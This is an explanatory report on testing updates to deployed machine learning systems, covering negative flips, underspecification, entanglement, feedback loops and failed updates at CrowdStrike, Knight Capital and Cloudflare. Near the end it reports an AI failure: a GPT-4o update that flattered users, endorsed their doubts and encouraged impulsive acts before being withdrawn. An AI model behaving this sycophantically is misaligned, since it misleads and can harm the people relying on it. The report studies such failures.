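# Testing updates to machine learning systems already in use

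## What an update to a learning system is, and why testing it first leaves gaps

A learning system is software that takes its behaviour from data rather than from rules written out by its developers. The developers choose a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a training procedure that adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Such systems flag card fraud, estimate the risk of heart surgery, find pedestrians in a car's camera image and write text. An update is any change to such a system once people are using it, whether to its model, training data, code, settings or instructions. Testing an update means finding out whether the new version is fit to replace the old one.

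Developers of rule-based software face that task too, and have decades of practice at it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, treats artificial intelligence that runs on human-written rules as "just software", to which the standard methods apply. Machine learning changes the tester's job. In a rule-based program, an engineer can find the line that sets a braking distance and work out what a new value will do. According to the US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), the behaviour of a deep neural network, the most common kind of large learned model, depends instead on parameters that can number in the billions. Training sets their values, so an auditor who reads the code learns little about whether the system is safe.

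Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, built an automated braking system that combines both kinds of software. The learned part is a pedestrian detector, which finds pedestrians in camera images and gives each a confidence score. The rule-based part is a controller that brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set safety threshold. The team ran the system in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a small off-the-shelf detector trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. When they varied only the size of the pedestrian, the detector's confidence scores for children were consistently too low to trigger the brakes, while its detection of adults stayed comparatively stable. Nobody had written a rule to ignore children, but a child fills less of the camera image, and the training photographs may have included too few small figures.

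### The kinds of update

The team's attempted repairs cover most of the ways a developer can update a learning system. In one, they replaced the detector with a larger model from the same family. This raised the score on a standard accuracy measure from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances. Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger model's processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since a car at 50 km/h covers only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Whatever the cause, improving the detector's score did not make the braking system safe.

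Changing a threshold, the confidence at which the system acts, is a smaller intervention that takes a developer seconds. A version that combined a different model with new thresholds missed fewer children but braked more often for no reason. Wherever the old version had correctly driven on and the new one braked, the update had caused a regression. A regression is something the old version did correctly and the new version does not, and a single case is called a negative flip. This meaning is unrelated to regression in statistics.

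Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. After the original detector was fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled images of children, the simulated car no longer hit the child in normal weather in any of the scenarios it had previously failed. In 50% fog, it went from never braking successfully to always doing so. Fine-tuning on 50 examples achieved almost nothing. The large gain needs some discounting because the new training images came from the same simulator as the tests, whereas the original ones were photographs, so part of the improvement may be the detector adjusting to the look of the simulator. The fog experiment had also used only five runs per type of pedestrian. Retraining on new data goes further than fine-tuning because the developer trains the model again on an updated dataset, which may change any part of its behaviour.

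A developer can also change the code around the model and leave the model itself unchanged. In the braking system, a new rule made the controller brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from every run to 2 runs in 25, although the detector was no better at detecting children than before. Other updates change the data pipeline, the steps that prepare an input for the model, such as cropping or resizing it. In systems that use a language model, developers can also change the prompt, the written instructions they place ahead of each user's request.

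Some updates come from a company other than the one that makes the product. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a consultation draft from an international forum of medical-device regulators, lists the risk that a device may get worse because another company changed the general-purpose model inside it.

A system can also need new tests when nobody has changed it. Its developer or regulator has approved it for certain operating conditions, meaning particular inputs, users and surroundings. Engineers of automated vehicles call these conditions the operational design domain, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives traffic-jam assistance and motorway driving as examples of features that must stay within such a domain. If a manufacturer starts selling the braking system in a foggier country without changing its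 software, the old test results no longer cover the images its cameras will capture.

The conditions may also change without anyone choosing to change them. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, as when new kinds of scooter appear on the roads or clothing fashions change. Equipment also ages. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), which sets out a process for developing and maintaining learned models, lists sensors that grow noisier or fail as one cause of declining performance. The Department of Defense uses "performance drift" more broadly, for any gap that opens between performance in testing and performance in the field, and names frequent software updates as one possible cause.

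All of this applies even to a locked model, which stays fixed in use until its developer releases a new version. Testers know exactly which model they are testing, although its performance can still fall as real-world conditions drift from its training data. A system that learns in service changes its own model using the data it encounters, so the version that passed the test may no longer exist a month later. IMDRF uses the term localization for an intermediate practice, retraining a device's model on local data for a particular site. Each hospital may then have its own model, which makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence about the next.

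### Why testing beforehand is incomplete

Nobody can list every input that a pedestrian detector will meet. Bennaceur and colleagues generated test scenes automatically from combinations of pedestrian size, crossing direction, clothing and weather, but they explicitly make no claim to completeness, because the space of possible scenes may be "large or effectively unbounded". Learning systems share this problem with aircraft, which meet more combinations of speed, height and weather than anyone can fly in trials. Aircraft testers try a number of points and assume that behaviour changes smoothly between them. They know in advance from physics where that assumption fails, such as near the speed of sound.

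The Department of Defense warns that, for many learned models, testers cannot reliably infer behavior between test points from the results at those points. A very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output. Failures can occur intermittently anywhere within the operating conditions, rather than clustering at the edges where a tester would look for them, and in most cases no theory predicts where. Test plans that interpolate between points therefore tend to make such a system look more predictable than it is. If an updated model passes at the earlier test points, that is weaker evidence about the cases in between than an engineer used to physical machines would expect.

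Narrowing the operating conditions helps, but less than one might hope. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) developed another pedestrian emergency brake, again in a simulator, and deliberately kept its operating conditions minimal. The safety case, the structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, was still large, with 34 separate items of evidence.

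A second difficulty, which would remain even if testers could try every input, is specifying the right answer to compare each result with. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) suggests that a specification for detecting pedestrians may have to cover their pose, extent, movement and activity, as well as lighting, clothing, crowd density and how much of the body is hidden. It may also have to state the detection range and the permissible uncertainty for each driving scenario. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners, who had difficulty stating requirements in advance and often fell back on example scenarios and descriptions of the operating conditions. The practitioners also reported trouble specifying edge cases and detecting when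 a vehicle has left its operating conditions.

Deciding what counts as a failure takes a lot of judgement. In the braking experiment, the designers counted missing a child in 50% fog as a genuine failure, but treated extreme fog as outside what the system should have to handle. An update makes these decisions harder because testers cannot simply treat the old version's behaviour as correct. Some of it was wrong, which is often why the developer is updating the system. If the new version brakes for a half-hidden figure and the old one did not, reviewers may disagree about whether the change is an improvement or a nuisance.

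Serious failures are also rare, at least in systems good enough to release, and an average hides them. The Department of Defense cautions that average or typical performance often describes a learning system badly, and expects testers to measure worst-case behaviour separately, with methods that search for inputs that make the model fail. Such a search can prove that a failure exists, but not how often drivers will meet it. Random trials do give a rate, but only for failures common enough to show up. A fault that occurs once in a hundred encounters would not appear in a series of 25 runs about three times in four, and the faults that matter on the road are far rarer than that. Borg and colleagues describe how the automotive safety standard ISO 21448 allows for this problem. Developers verify the system against the hazardous scenarios they know, explore further for those they do not know,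 and estimate how likely the system is to meet an unknown one.

The remaining gap is that a test before release measures a system among people who have not yet grown used to it. IMDRF warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system over one's own knowledge, and notes that such risks may develop over time and go undetected in both testing and early use. Clinicians may also lose skills that they no longer practise. A driver who has come to trust automatic braking might watch the road less, and a detector that misses one child in a thousand would then be more dangerous than it was in trials with attentive drivers. Using a system can also change its surroundings. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) includes feedback effects among the causes of drift. For instance, a bank that blocks every payment its model flags gives fraudsters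 a reason to change their methods, and may never find out which of the blocked payments were honest. Longer laboratory testing cannot reveal these effects, because they begin only with use.

### Keeping the old version, testing longer, or releasing under limits

Leaving a working system alone avoids the risks these gaps create, but it carries its own risk, which ordinary testing tends to hide. Developers usually test a model on examples held back from training, which come from the same period as the training data. *Drift Happens* (2026) points out that a model can score well on these examples and still fail on later inputs.

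Medical models can become much less accurate over time. Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022), in *AI Gone Astray*, trained models on public hospital records to imitate commercial tools that predict sepsis, a deadly but treatable condition. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the worst case, AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, from moderately useful to nearly worthless. Only some of the models declined, and all were imitations of the products hospitals use. But decline is not limited to sepsis models. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes an evaluation of five models for predicting the risk of cardiac surgery, which found strong evidence of decline over time in British data from 2012 to 2019. In *Temporal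 Generalization* (2025), a model trained once in January 2012 falls steadily further behind one that its developers updated every month.

Updating a model recovers part of the performance it loses as data changes. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), an unchanged fraud detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of frauds it catches, dropped from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. Retrained versions scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher but also declined. Drift may not explain the whole fall, because fraud became slightly rarer during the study, which lowers F1 even for a model that is no worse at detecting it. Each retraining also adds expense and may cause regressions. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* calls for a fresh evaluation of every update and a comparison with earlier versions. Retraining at every small sign of change means repeating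 that evaluation often, while waiting lets errors accumulate. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* focuses on this trade-off.

Testing an update for longer before release provides more evidence about inputs and rare failures. Meanwhile, the old version stays in use with its known faults, which in the braking example include hitting children. The test data also age, so a long enough trial shows how the update would have performed on last year's roads.

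The remaining option is a limited release, in which the developer accepts that some evidence will come only from use and restricts the harm that the new version can do in the meantime. IMDRF describes a phased release across several sites, so that a manufacturer can find safety problems and differences in performance before full-scale deployment. The Department of Defense also recommends fielding in phases, with continuous monitoring and performance thresholds that trigger intervention. For the pedestrian detector, a manufacturer might put the fine-tuned model into a few hundred cars, allow it to operate only in clear weather, and keep the cautious braking rule in place. The weather restriction would help little, however, unless the car could detect when fog had set in, which the practitioners interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues found hard.

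## Why changing a learning system introduces new failures

A manufacturer that tries out a new pedestrian detector in a few hundred cars does so partly to guard against failures caused by the update itself. Some come from mistakes, such as mislabelled training images or a typo in the code. Others occur even though every step went as planned and the new model scores higher than the old one. Failures of this second kind arise in six main ways, most of which also occur in some form in ordinary software.

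### Entanglement

Programmers try to build software from modules, parts with a fixed task and a fixed way of exchanging data with the rest. A faster sorting routine, for example, still returns the same sorted list, so the other parts work as before. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, argues that learned models are hard to divide this way because of entanglement, which it sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model combines many input signals and the values of one signal change, retraining may change the weight that the model gives to all the others. Adding or removing a signal, changing a training setting, or changing the selection of data can have the same effect.

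Changing one part of a learning system can cause failures elsewhere because training divides weight among overlapping signals. Suppose a fraud detector receives the distance between a shop and the customer's home, and also whether the shop is abroad. Both signals predict much of the same fraud, so the model gives some weight to each. If a new data supplier makes the distances less accurate, retraining shifts weight to the foreign-shop signal. Customers who live near a border and shop across it then get higher fraud scores, although nobody changed that signal. In a deep network, the effect is harder to follow because a single parameter helps process many kinds of input.

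Entanglement also occurs between models. In a car, one model may estimate how far away each part of the scene is and pass the estimates to a second model that finds pedestrians. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes one model better on its own test but makes a model that depends on it worse, even after developers have retrained the dependent model on the new outputs. The retraining condition matters because a pedestrian detector would probably do worse at first if the new distance estimates were unfamiliar, but retraining should fix that.

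Improving one model may not improve a second model that depends on it. To explain why, Wu and colleagues split the second model's error into three parts. The first part remains however good the second model is, because the first model has discarded information the second one needs. For example, an image model could get better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same internal description, which would leave a second model little information for identifying breeds. The second part arises when the second model is too simple to use the information it receives. In one constructed example, more accurate positions turn a roughly straight boundary between two groups of points into a curved one, but the second model can draw only straight lines. The third part comes from having too few training examples, since a more complicated boundary takes more examples to learn.

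Systems with several models can fail in other ways too. When two models make different mistakes, their disagreements give a third model useful information. If an update makes one of them behave just like the other, that model may become more accurate but add no information the other doesn't already provide. Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. They accept that improving one model often helps the models that depend on it. Their work shows that the opposite can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does in products.

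Several changes can also do harm together when each is harmless alone, so testing them separately is not enough to show that a release containing all of them is safe. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that revises itself in rounds while in use. In its tenth round, one version of the system accepted seven individually safe changes at once. It then recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, whereas it had previously been better at recognising fakes. Ten more rounds of revision did not restore the earlier balance. This happened in one run out of 49.

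Ordinary programs also have unwanted interactions, and many are less modular than textbooks recommend, but compilers and linkers can list which pieces of code depend on which others. Sculley and colleagues noted that equivalent tools for data were far less common. In their example, a shop renumbers its products, and a model receives both the old and new numbers. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers because they look redundant, and the model fails on the products for which it still relied on them.

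### Negative flips

Comparing two versions by accuracy shows only the difference between the number of cases the update fixed and the number it broke. Suppose the old model gets 9,000 of 10,000 test cases right, and the new one gets 9,200 right by fixing 500 of the old errors and making 300 new ones. The new errors are the negative flips. They make up more than a third of the new model's 800 errors, and users of the old version have not seen them before.

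An increase in accuracy from 90% to 92% on 10,000 cases could come from an update that fixes 200 errors and introduces none, or from one that fixes 1,000 and introduces 800. To tell which happened, the developer has to run both versions on the same cases and compare the answers one by one.

Researchers turn the number of flips into a rate in two ways. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide by all the test cases:

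negative flips ÷ all cases = 300 ÷ 10,000 = 3%

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old model got right:

negative flips ÷ cases the old model got right = 300 ÷ 9,000 = 3.3%

The results are close here because the old model was seldom wrong, but they differ widely when the old model is weaker. Sheng and Lu compared two successive language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. The newer model wrongly answered 365 of the 1,245 questions that the older one had answered correctly. That is 29.3% by Sheng and Lu's formula, which divides by the number the older model got right, and 12.2% by Yan and colleagues' formula, which divides by the total number of questions. Published rates are therefore not comparable unless they use the same denominator.

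Yan and colleagues also compare the number of flips with the number expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. In the worked example, the new model is wrong on 8% of all cases, so unrelated errors would produce 720 flips among the 9,000 cases the old model got right. The actual 300 flips are about 42% of that number. This relative rate makes it easier to compare models of different accuracy, since a model that is wrong more often can produce more flips.

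Their measurements come from image classification, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) made similar measurements on language tasks, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They used BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune for each task. Each rate below is a share of all test cases.

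| What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative flips | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the training run, image model | 69.8% | 69.7% | 6.4% | Yan and colleagues |
| Larger image model of the same family | 69.8% | 74.2% | 4.9% | Yan and colleagues |
| Image model of a different design | 69.8% | 77.1% | 4.0% | Yan and colleagues |
| Twice as many training images per category | 71.4% | 76.4% | 4.0% | Yan and colleagues |
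| 1,000 categories instead of 500 (accuracy on the original 500) | 80.7% | 76.4% | 8.1% | Yan and colleagues |
| Random seed only, language model, average of seven tasks | 84.6% | 84.1% | 4.3% | Xie and colleagues |
| Larger language model, average of seven tasks | 84.6% | 86.1% | 4.6% | Xie and colleagues |

A random seed is the number from which a computer generates the random choices in training, such as a model's initial parameters. Changing the seed is about the smallest change a developer can make, but on average it turned 4.3% of the language cases from right to wrong. The rate ranged from 1.95% to 11.43% across the seven tasks. The highest figure is somewhat suspect because that task had only about 300 test cases and accuracy on it also fell by four percentage points. Xie and colleagues write that the seed's effect is up to 3.56%, but several figures in their own tables are higher.

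Yan and colleagues attribute the flips to training, which starts from random parameters and corrects them in small steps until the average error stops falling. Very different sets of parameters can reach about the same average error but produce errors on different cases. Two copies of a large image model that differed only in their starting parameters both scored 78.3%, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images. If gains and losses are equal, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors in about one case in twenty without improving overall accuracy.

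Switching to a much better model reduces the number of new errors but doesn't eliminate them. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an image model from 2012, with a far more accurate successor, the new model got about 3% of cases wrong that AlexNet had got right. In a task that involved matching duplicate questions, moving to the larger BERT model raised accuracy by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.82% of cases went from right to wrong, eight times the net gain.

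All these models make errors far more often than would be acceptable in a car's brakes. Every flip is by definition an error of the new model, so a model with an error rate of 0.1% cannot have a flip rate above 0.1%. Very accurate systems should therefore have far lower flip rates than those in the table. New errors could still be a large share of the few errors that remain, and that share matters more to a safety engineer than the flip rate.

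The findings also hold for recent kinds of model. Sheng and Lu tested five updates, each replacing a published language model with a newer one from the same family. On difficult multiple-choice questions, the new versions lost between 24.7% and 29.3% of the old ones' correct answers, while overall accuracy ranged from slightly lower to 14 points higher. I think these rates overstate the loss of knowledge. The old models answered well under half of the questions correctly, so some of their right answers must have been lucky guesses that the new versions would not reliably repeat. On school mathematics problems, which have no options to guess from, four of the five updates lost between 2.6% and 8.1% of the old model's correct answers. The fifth lost 23.6%, although its accuracy rose by almost 13 points. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without an extended reasoning phase,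 so the rates may not apply to the largest systems.

In ordinary software, regressions normally appear only after someone changes something, such as the source code or the build tools. Retraining a machine learning model can cause them even when the data and code stay the same, because the old and new models may disagree on thousands of cases. Developers can reduce these regressions by training the new model to stay close to the old one where the old one was right, but the methods tested so far do not eliminate them.

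### Underspecification

Running both versions on the same test set lets developers count the flips in it, but some differences between versions do not show up there. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples of the training data but behave differently elsewhere. The developer gets one of these models more or less by chance. Retraining can produce a different one, which may be worse in conditions that the test set leaves out, even if its score is the same.

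A fault due to underspecification differs from one that the training data cause in every model. D'Amour and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks, because surgeons had drawn them around lesions that doctors judged cancerous. The ink did predict cancer in those data, so any model trained to score well would have learned to use it. Such a fault survives retraining, and testers who know about it can look for it again. A fault due to underspecification may appear in one version and disappear in the next.

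To measure the effect, the team trained 50 copies of an image model on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the team strongly pixelated the same pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the clean pictures barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies chosen at random gave different answers about half the time.

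The pixelation result is limited evidence, because a model that is right on one picture in five is useless whichever copy one picks. But the team found the same pattern in 30 copies of a larger and much better model. These copies averaged 46.2% on low-contrast pictures with a spread of 1.9 points, compared with a spread of 0.1 points on the ordinary test. More data and a larger model had raised the scores without making behavior on unusual pictures consistent across copies.

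The medical experiments are closer to a real update. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training pictures came from several types of camera, and the team kept pictures from another type for testing. The copies differed more from each other on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test. Only 287 pictures came from that camera, but the smaller sample does not fully explain the larger differences. Two of the copies gave risk estimates that matched the true frequency of disease almost equally well for every familiar camera, but on the new camera one copy's estimates matched it less well than the other's. A clinic that bought such a camera could find that the old version worked with it and the retrained version did not, although both had passed the same test.

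They repeated the experiment with a model that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy within some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did, so a fairness check could pass one copy and fail another produced by the same procedure. The evidence is weaker here because the variation looked larger than chance would produce for only one skin type, and the team calls the analysis exploratory.

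Updating a language model can break whole skills as well as scattered cases. Xie and colleagues wrote sets of 500 simple test sentences, each set testing one skill. The old model made no errors when a word was replaced with a synonym. After the update to the larger BERT model, five versions trained with different seeds failed an average of 77% of these cases. On one test of active and passive sentences, the old model failed 0.1% of cases and the new versions failed 95.5%, even though the larger model had higher average accuracy. Each version tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a set. This suggests each training run learns its own rules of thumb, which work equally well on the usual test data. A small test of the right skill can therefore expose a failure that thousands of general test cases miss.

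An update to ordinary software can change behavior that its specification leaves open, such as the order in which a program lists two items of equal rank. A learned model's specification leaves far more open because it is little more than a set of examples and a score.

### Fine-tuning and new categories

Fine-tuning a model to correct one fault can also change the rest of its behaviour, though developers often hope it won't. Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the new examples, and a parameter that helps to recognise a child may also help to recognise an adult or a cyclist. Unless the developer mixes in older examples or penalises departures from the old model, mistakes on everything else do not affect training. When Bennaceur and colleagues fine-tuned their pedestrian detector on images of children, they also changed how it detected adults, for better or worse.

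Fine-tuning two versions from the same model may not cause many fewer negative flips, cases that go from right to wrong, than training them from scratch. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned one image model twice on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species. The two resulting models' overall error rates differed by less than half a percentage point, but 7.8% of all cases went from right to wrong between them. That was 32% of the number expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, compared with 30% for models trained from scratch on ImageNet. The comparison is loose because the photographs were different too. The team also found negative flips when they added images or categories and continued training from the old model's own parameters.

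Adding categories is especially harmful, as the table above shows for the step from 500 to 1,000. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A classifier scores every category and chooses the one with the highest score. The margin is the correct category's lead over its closest rival. Each new category is another possible rival, so margins tend to shrink, and then a small shift in the scores is enough to change the answer. Training on more categories can also push the model towards general features that suit all of them and away from details that used to identify a particular one.

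Ricci and colleagues measured the damage by training a model on some of the categories in a collection and then training a new one on all of them. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, the error rate on the original categories rose from 33.3% to 40.4%, and 14.0% of the test pictures in those categories flipped from right to wrong. On ImageNet, the error rate rose from 25.6% to 28.4%, and 9.2% of cases flipped. Some of this loss comes from the harder task, since a classifier with more options has more ways to be wrong, but users who need only the old categories still get worse results. For example, a hospital that asks for rare diseases to be added to the list its scan-reading model can report may get worse results for the common ones.

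Adding a product type to a list in an ordinary program does not normally change how the program handles the existing types. It can if the types share code, but a programmer can read that code to see what else depends on it. Programmers cannot check a fine-tuned model this way, so testers have to rerun the tests for behaviour that nobody intended to change. For a general-purpose language model, no test set comes close to covering all of that behaviour.

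### Feedback

Developers retrain a model on records of events that the old version helped to cause. If the old version's warnings prevented harm, those records understate the risk to patients who get no warning, and the new version can fail to warn. Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn of sepsis. Among 1,000 patients with a certain combination of signs, 200 would develop it without early treatment. The model estimates their risk at 20% and raises an alarm, doctors treat them early, and only 80 develop sepsis. The hospital then retrains the model on that year's records, in which such patients have a risk of 8%. If the alarm sounds only above 10%, the new version doesn't raise it for these patients, the early treatment stops, and the number of cases rises back towards 200.

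A test on recent records would not expose the fault, because 8% is the correct figure for those records. To detect it, the hospital would have to know which patients were treated because of an alarm, and what would have happened to them without that treatment. Retraining again on records from the period when the alarm was silent would raise the estimate and restore the alarm. Regular updates could therefore keep switching the alarm on and off, with each version looking accurate on the data its developers had.

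Sculley and colleagues call the general form of this a direct feedback loop, in which a model influences which data it is later trained on. They suggest adding some randomness to the model's decisions or shielding part of the data from its influence. Adding randomness is easier for an online shop, which can show a few random products to find out what its customers would have bought, than for a hospital, which would have to withhold alarms from randomly chosen patients.

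Feedback loops can also run through other systems. If one model chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them, improving the first changes what visitors click on, and therefore the data the second learns from. Sculley and colleagues point out that this can happen between companies, as when two firms' models for predicting share prices affect each other through the market. These effects are harder to notice when they build up gradually, as they may if developers seldom update the models. The account draws on Google's experience of running large systems and includes no failure rates, so it is better evidence that these loops occur than of how large their effects are.

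A program with fixed rules can also affect its own inputs, as when an automatic trading program moves the prices it reacts to. But its rules change only when a programmer edits them, while a retrained model can learn from data affected by its own past decisions without anyone deciding that it should.

### Users and software adapted to the old errors

An update can do harm by correcting a mistake. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that uses a signal from another system that has always been slightly wrong. The model has learned to compensate for the error. When the team responsible for that signal corrects it without telling anyone, the model keeps compensating, and its results suddenly get worse. Retraining would usually fix this, provided that somebody notices the cause.

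Developers sometimes create the same dependence on purpose. If a model almost fits a new task, they can quickly train a small second model to correct its output, and perhaps a third to correct the second for yet another task. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade and warn that it can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse. The team responsible for the first model may not know that the others exist. When a model's predictions are available in shared files or logs, engineers elsewhere in a company tend to use them without asking, so the model's team cannot test an update against all the software that depends on it.

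People also adapt to a model's errors, and can do so without noticing. Suppose a radiologist works with a model that reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong, all of them among the 150 patients with metal implants. She has learned to read those 150 scans herself, and gets 140 right. She accepts the model's answers on the other 850, which are all correct, so 10 errors remain. An update then halves the model's errors to 50, but 45 of them are scattered among the patients without implants. If she keeps to her old habits, she still makes 10 errors on the implant scans and now accepts 45 elsewhere, so the errors that reach patients rise from 10 to 55 even though the model's accuracy has improved from 90% to 95%.

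These numbers are invented, and the example is extreme because few models make all their mistakes on one recognisable type of case. It still shows why the number of negative flips can matter more than accuracy. All 45 errors she lets through are on cases the old model got right, so she had good reason to trust the model on them. She could learn the new pattern in time, if there is one, but a developer who releases updates every few weeks gives her little chance.

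The same problem affects less serious products. Yan and colleagues give the example of software that sorts a photo collection, whose owners feel that it has got worse when they see new mistakes in familiar photographs, even if it now makes fewer mistakes in total. In 2020 they wrote that developers seldom updated such classifiers because an update might break the surrounding system. In 2026, Sheng and Lu observed that the leading language models change frequently, so the people and programs that rely on them have to readjust more often.

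Of the six mechanisms, this one has the closest parallel in ordinary software. Programs often depend on a quirk or fault in another program, and break when its maintainers correct it. The maintainers can announce what they corrected, whereas a developer who retrains a model can announce that it is more accurate but cannot list every answer that has changed, because most of the inputs have not arrived yet.

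## How this compares with failed updates of ordinary civilian software

The maintainers of an ordinary program can usually find the code behind a failure, and six failed updates show how much this helps. Three involve ordinary software: a security company crashed millions of computers, a stockbroker's program sent out unwanted orders, and a network company's servers stopped delivering websites. The others involve machine learning systems: a chatbot began to flatter its users, a family of language models gave worse answers for a month, and driverless taxis passed stopped school buses. Most of the details come from the organisations responsible, which know the most about what went wrong but also have an interest in how it looks.

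### Three failures of ordinary software

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. New versions go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sends small files that describe new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classes these files as configuration data rather than code. The files did not go through the same stages, and customers had much less control over when they arrived.

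At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files, and Windows computers that received it crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024), and disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the underlying fault to a template for describing attacks, which the company had added in February, almost five months before the failure. The template's definition had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because the early files all had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value. The July file was the first to require a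 particular value there, and the program tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike had tested the template repeatedly, but none of the tests would have exposed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program, the validator, checked each file before release, but it was based on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. The company ran a stress test in March and then released four files without trouble. It lists those successes among its reasons for trusting the July file. Microsoft's certification tests covered Falcon only with the files that existed at the time.

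Withdrawing the file stopped more machines from crashing but did not repair those that already had. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that just over 97% of Windows machines were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, updated a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked, as Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the regulator's case. On 1 August 2012, orders that reached this server activated old code. That code had once included a function that counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight had since moved the function and never retested the old code, which now sent orders without stopping.

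The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that 212 small customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million. The firm had ignored error messages before the orders went out, according to MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013). The SEC (2013) also faulted Knight for not adequately reviewing whether its safeguards worked.

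An ordinary software fault caused the outage at Cloudflare, a company whose network delivers other companies' websites, although a machine learning model was involved. The model estimates whether a visitor is a person or an automated program (a bot), using input signals, called features, that the surrounding software reads from a file. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database, and the database began to put duplicate entries into this file. According to Cloudflare's own report (2025), the file doubled in size and spread to every machine in its network. It then exceeded a fixed limit of 200 features in the software that handles traffic, so the software crashed and visitors saw error pages.

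The failures began at 11:20 UTC. Engineers at first suspected an attack, then found the file, stopped it from spreading and replaced it with an earlier one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and recovery was complete by 17:06. Some customers were still using an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of 0. Any website that used the scores to decide whom to let in was relying on a meaningless number, and its owner saw no error page that would have revealed the problem.

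### Three failures of learning systems

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By 29 April, OpenAI was withdrawing the update, as it announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

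OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. In a second post, it says that its offline evaluations, run without live users, generally looked good. It had also run A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of users on the old one. The small group seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It now says that the evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy and that the A/B tests did not collect the right signals.

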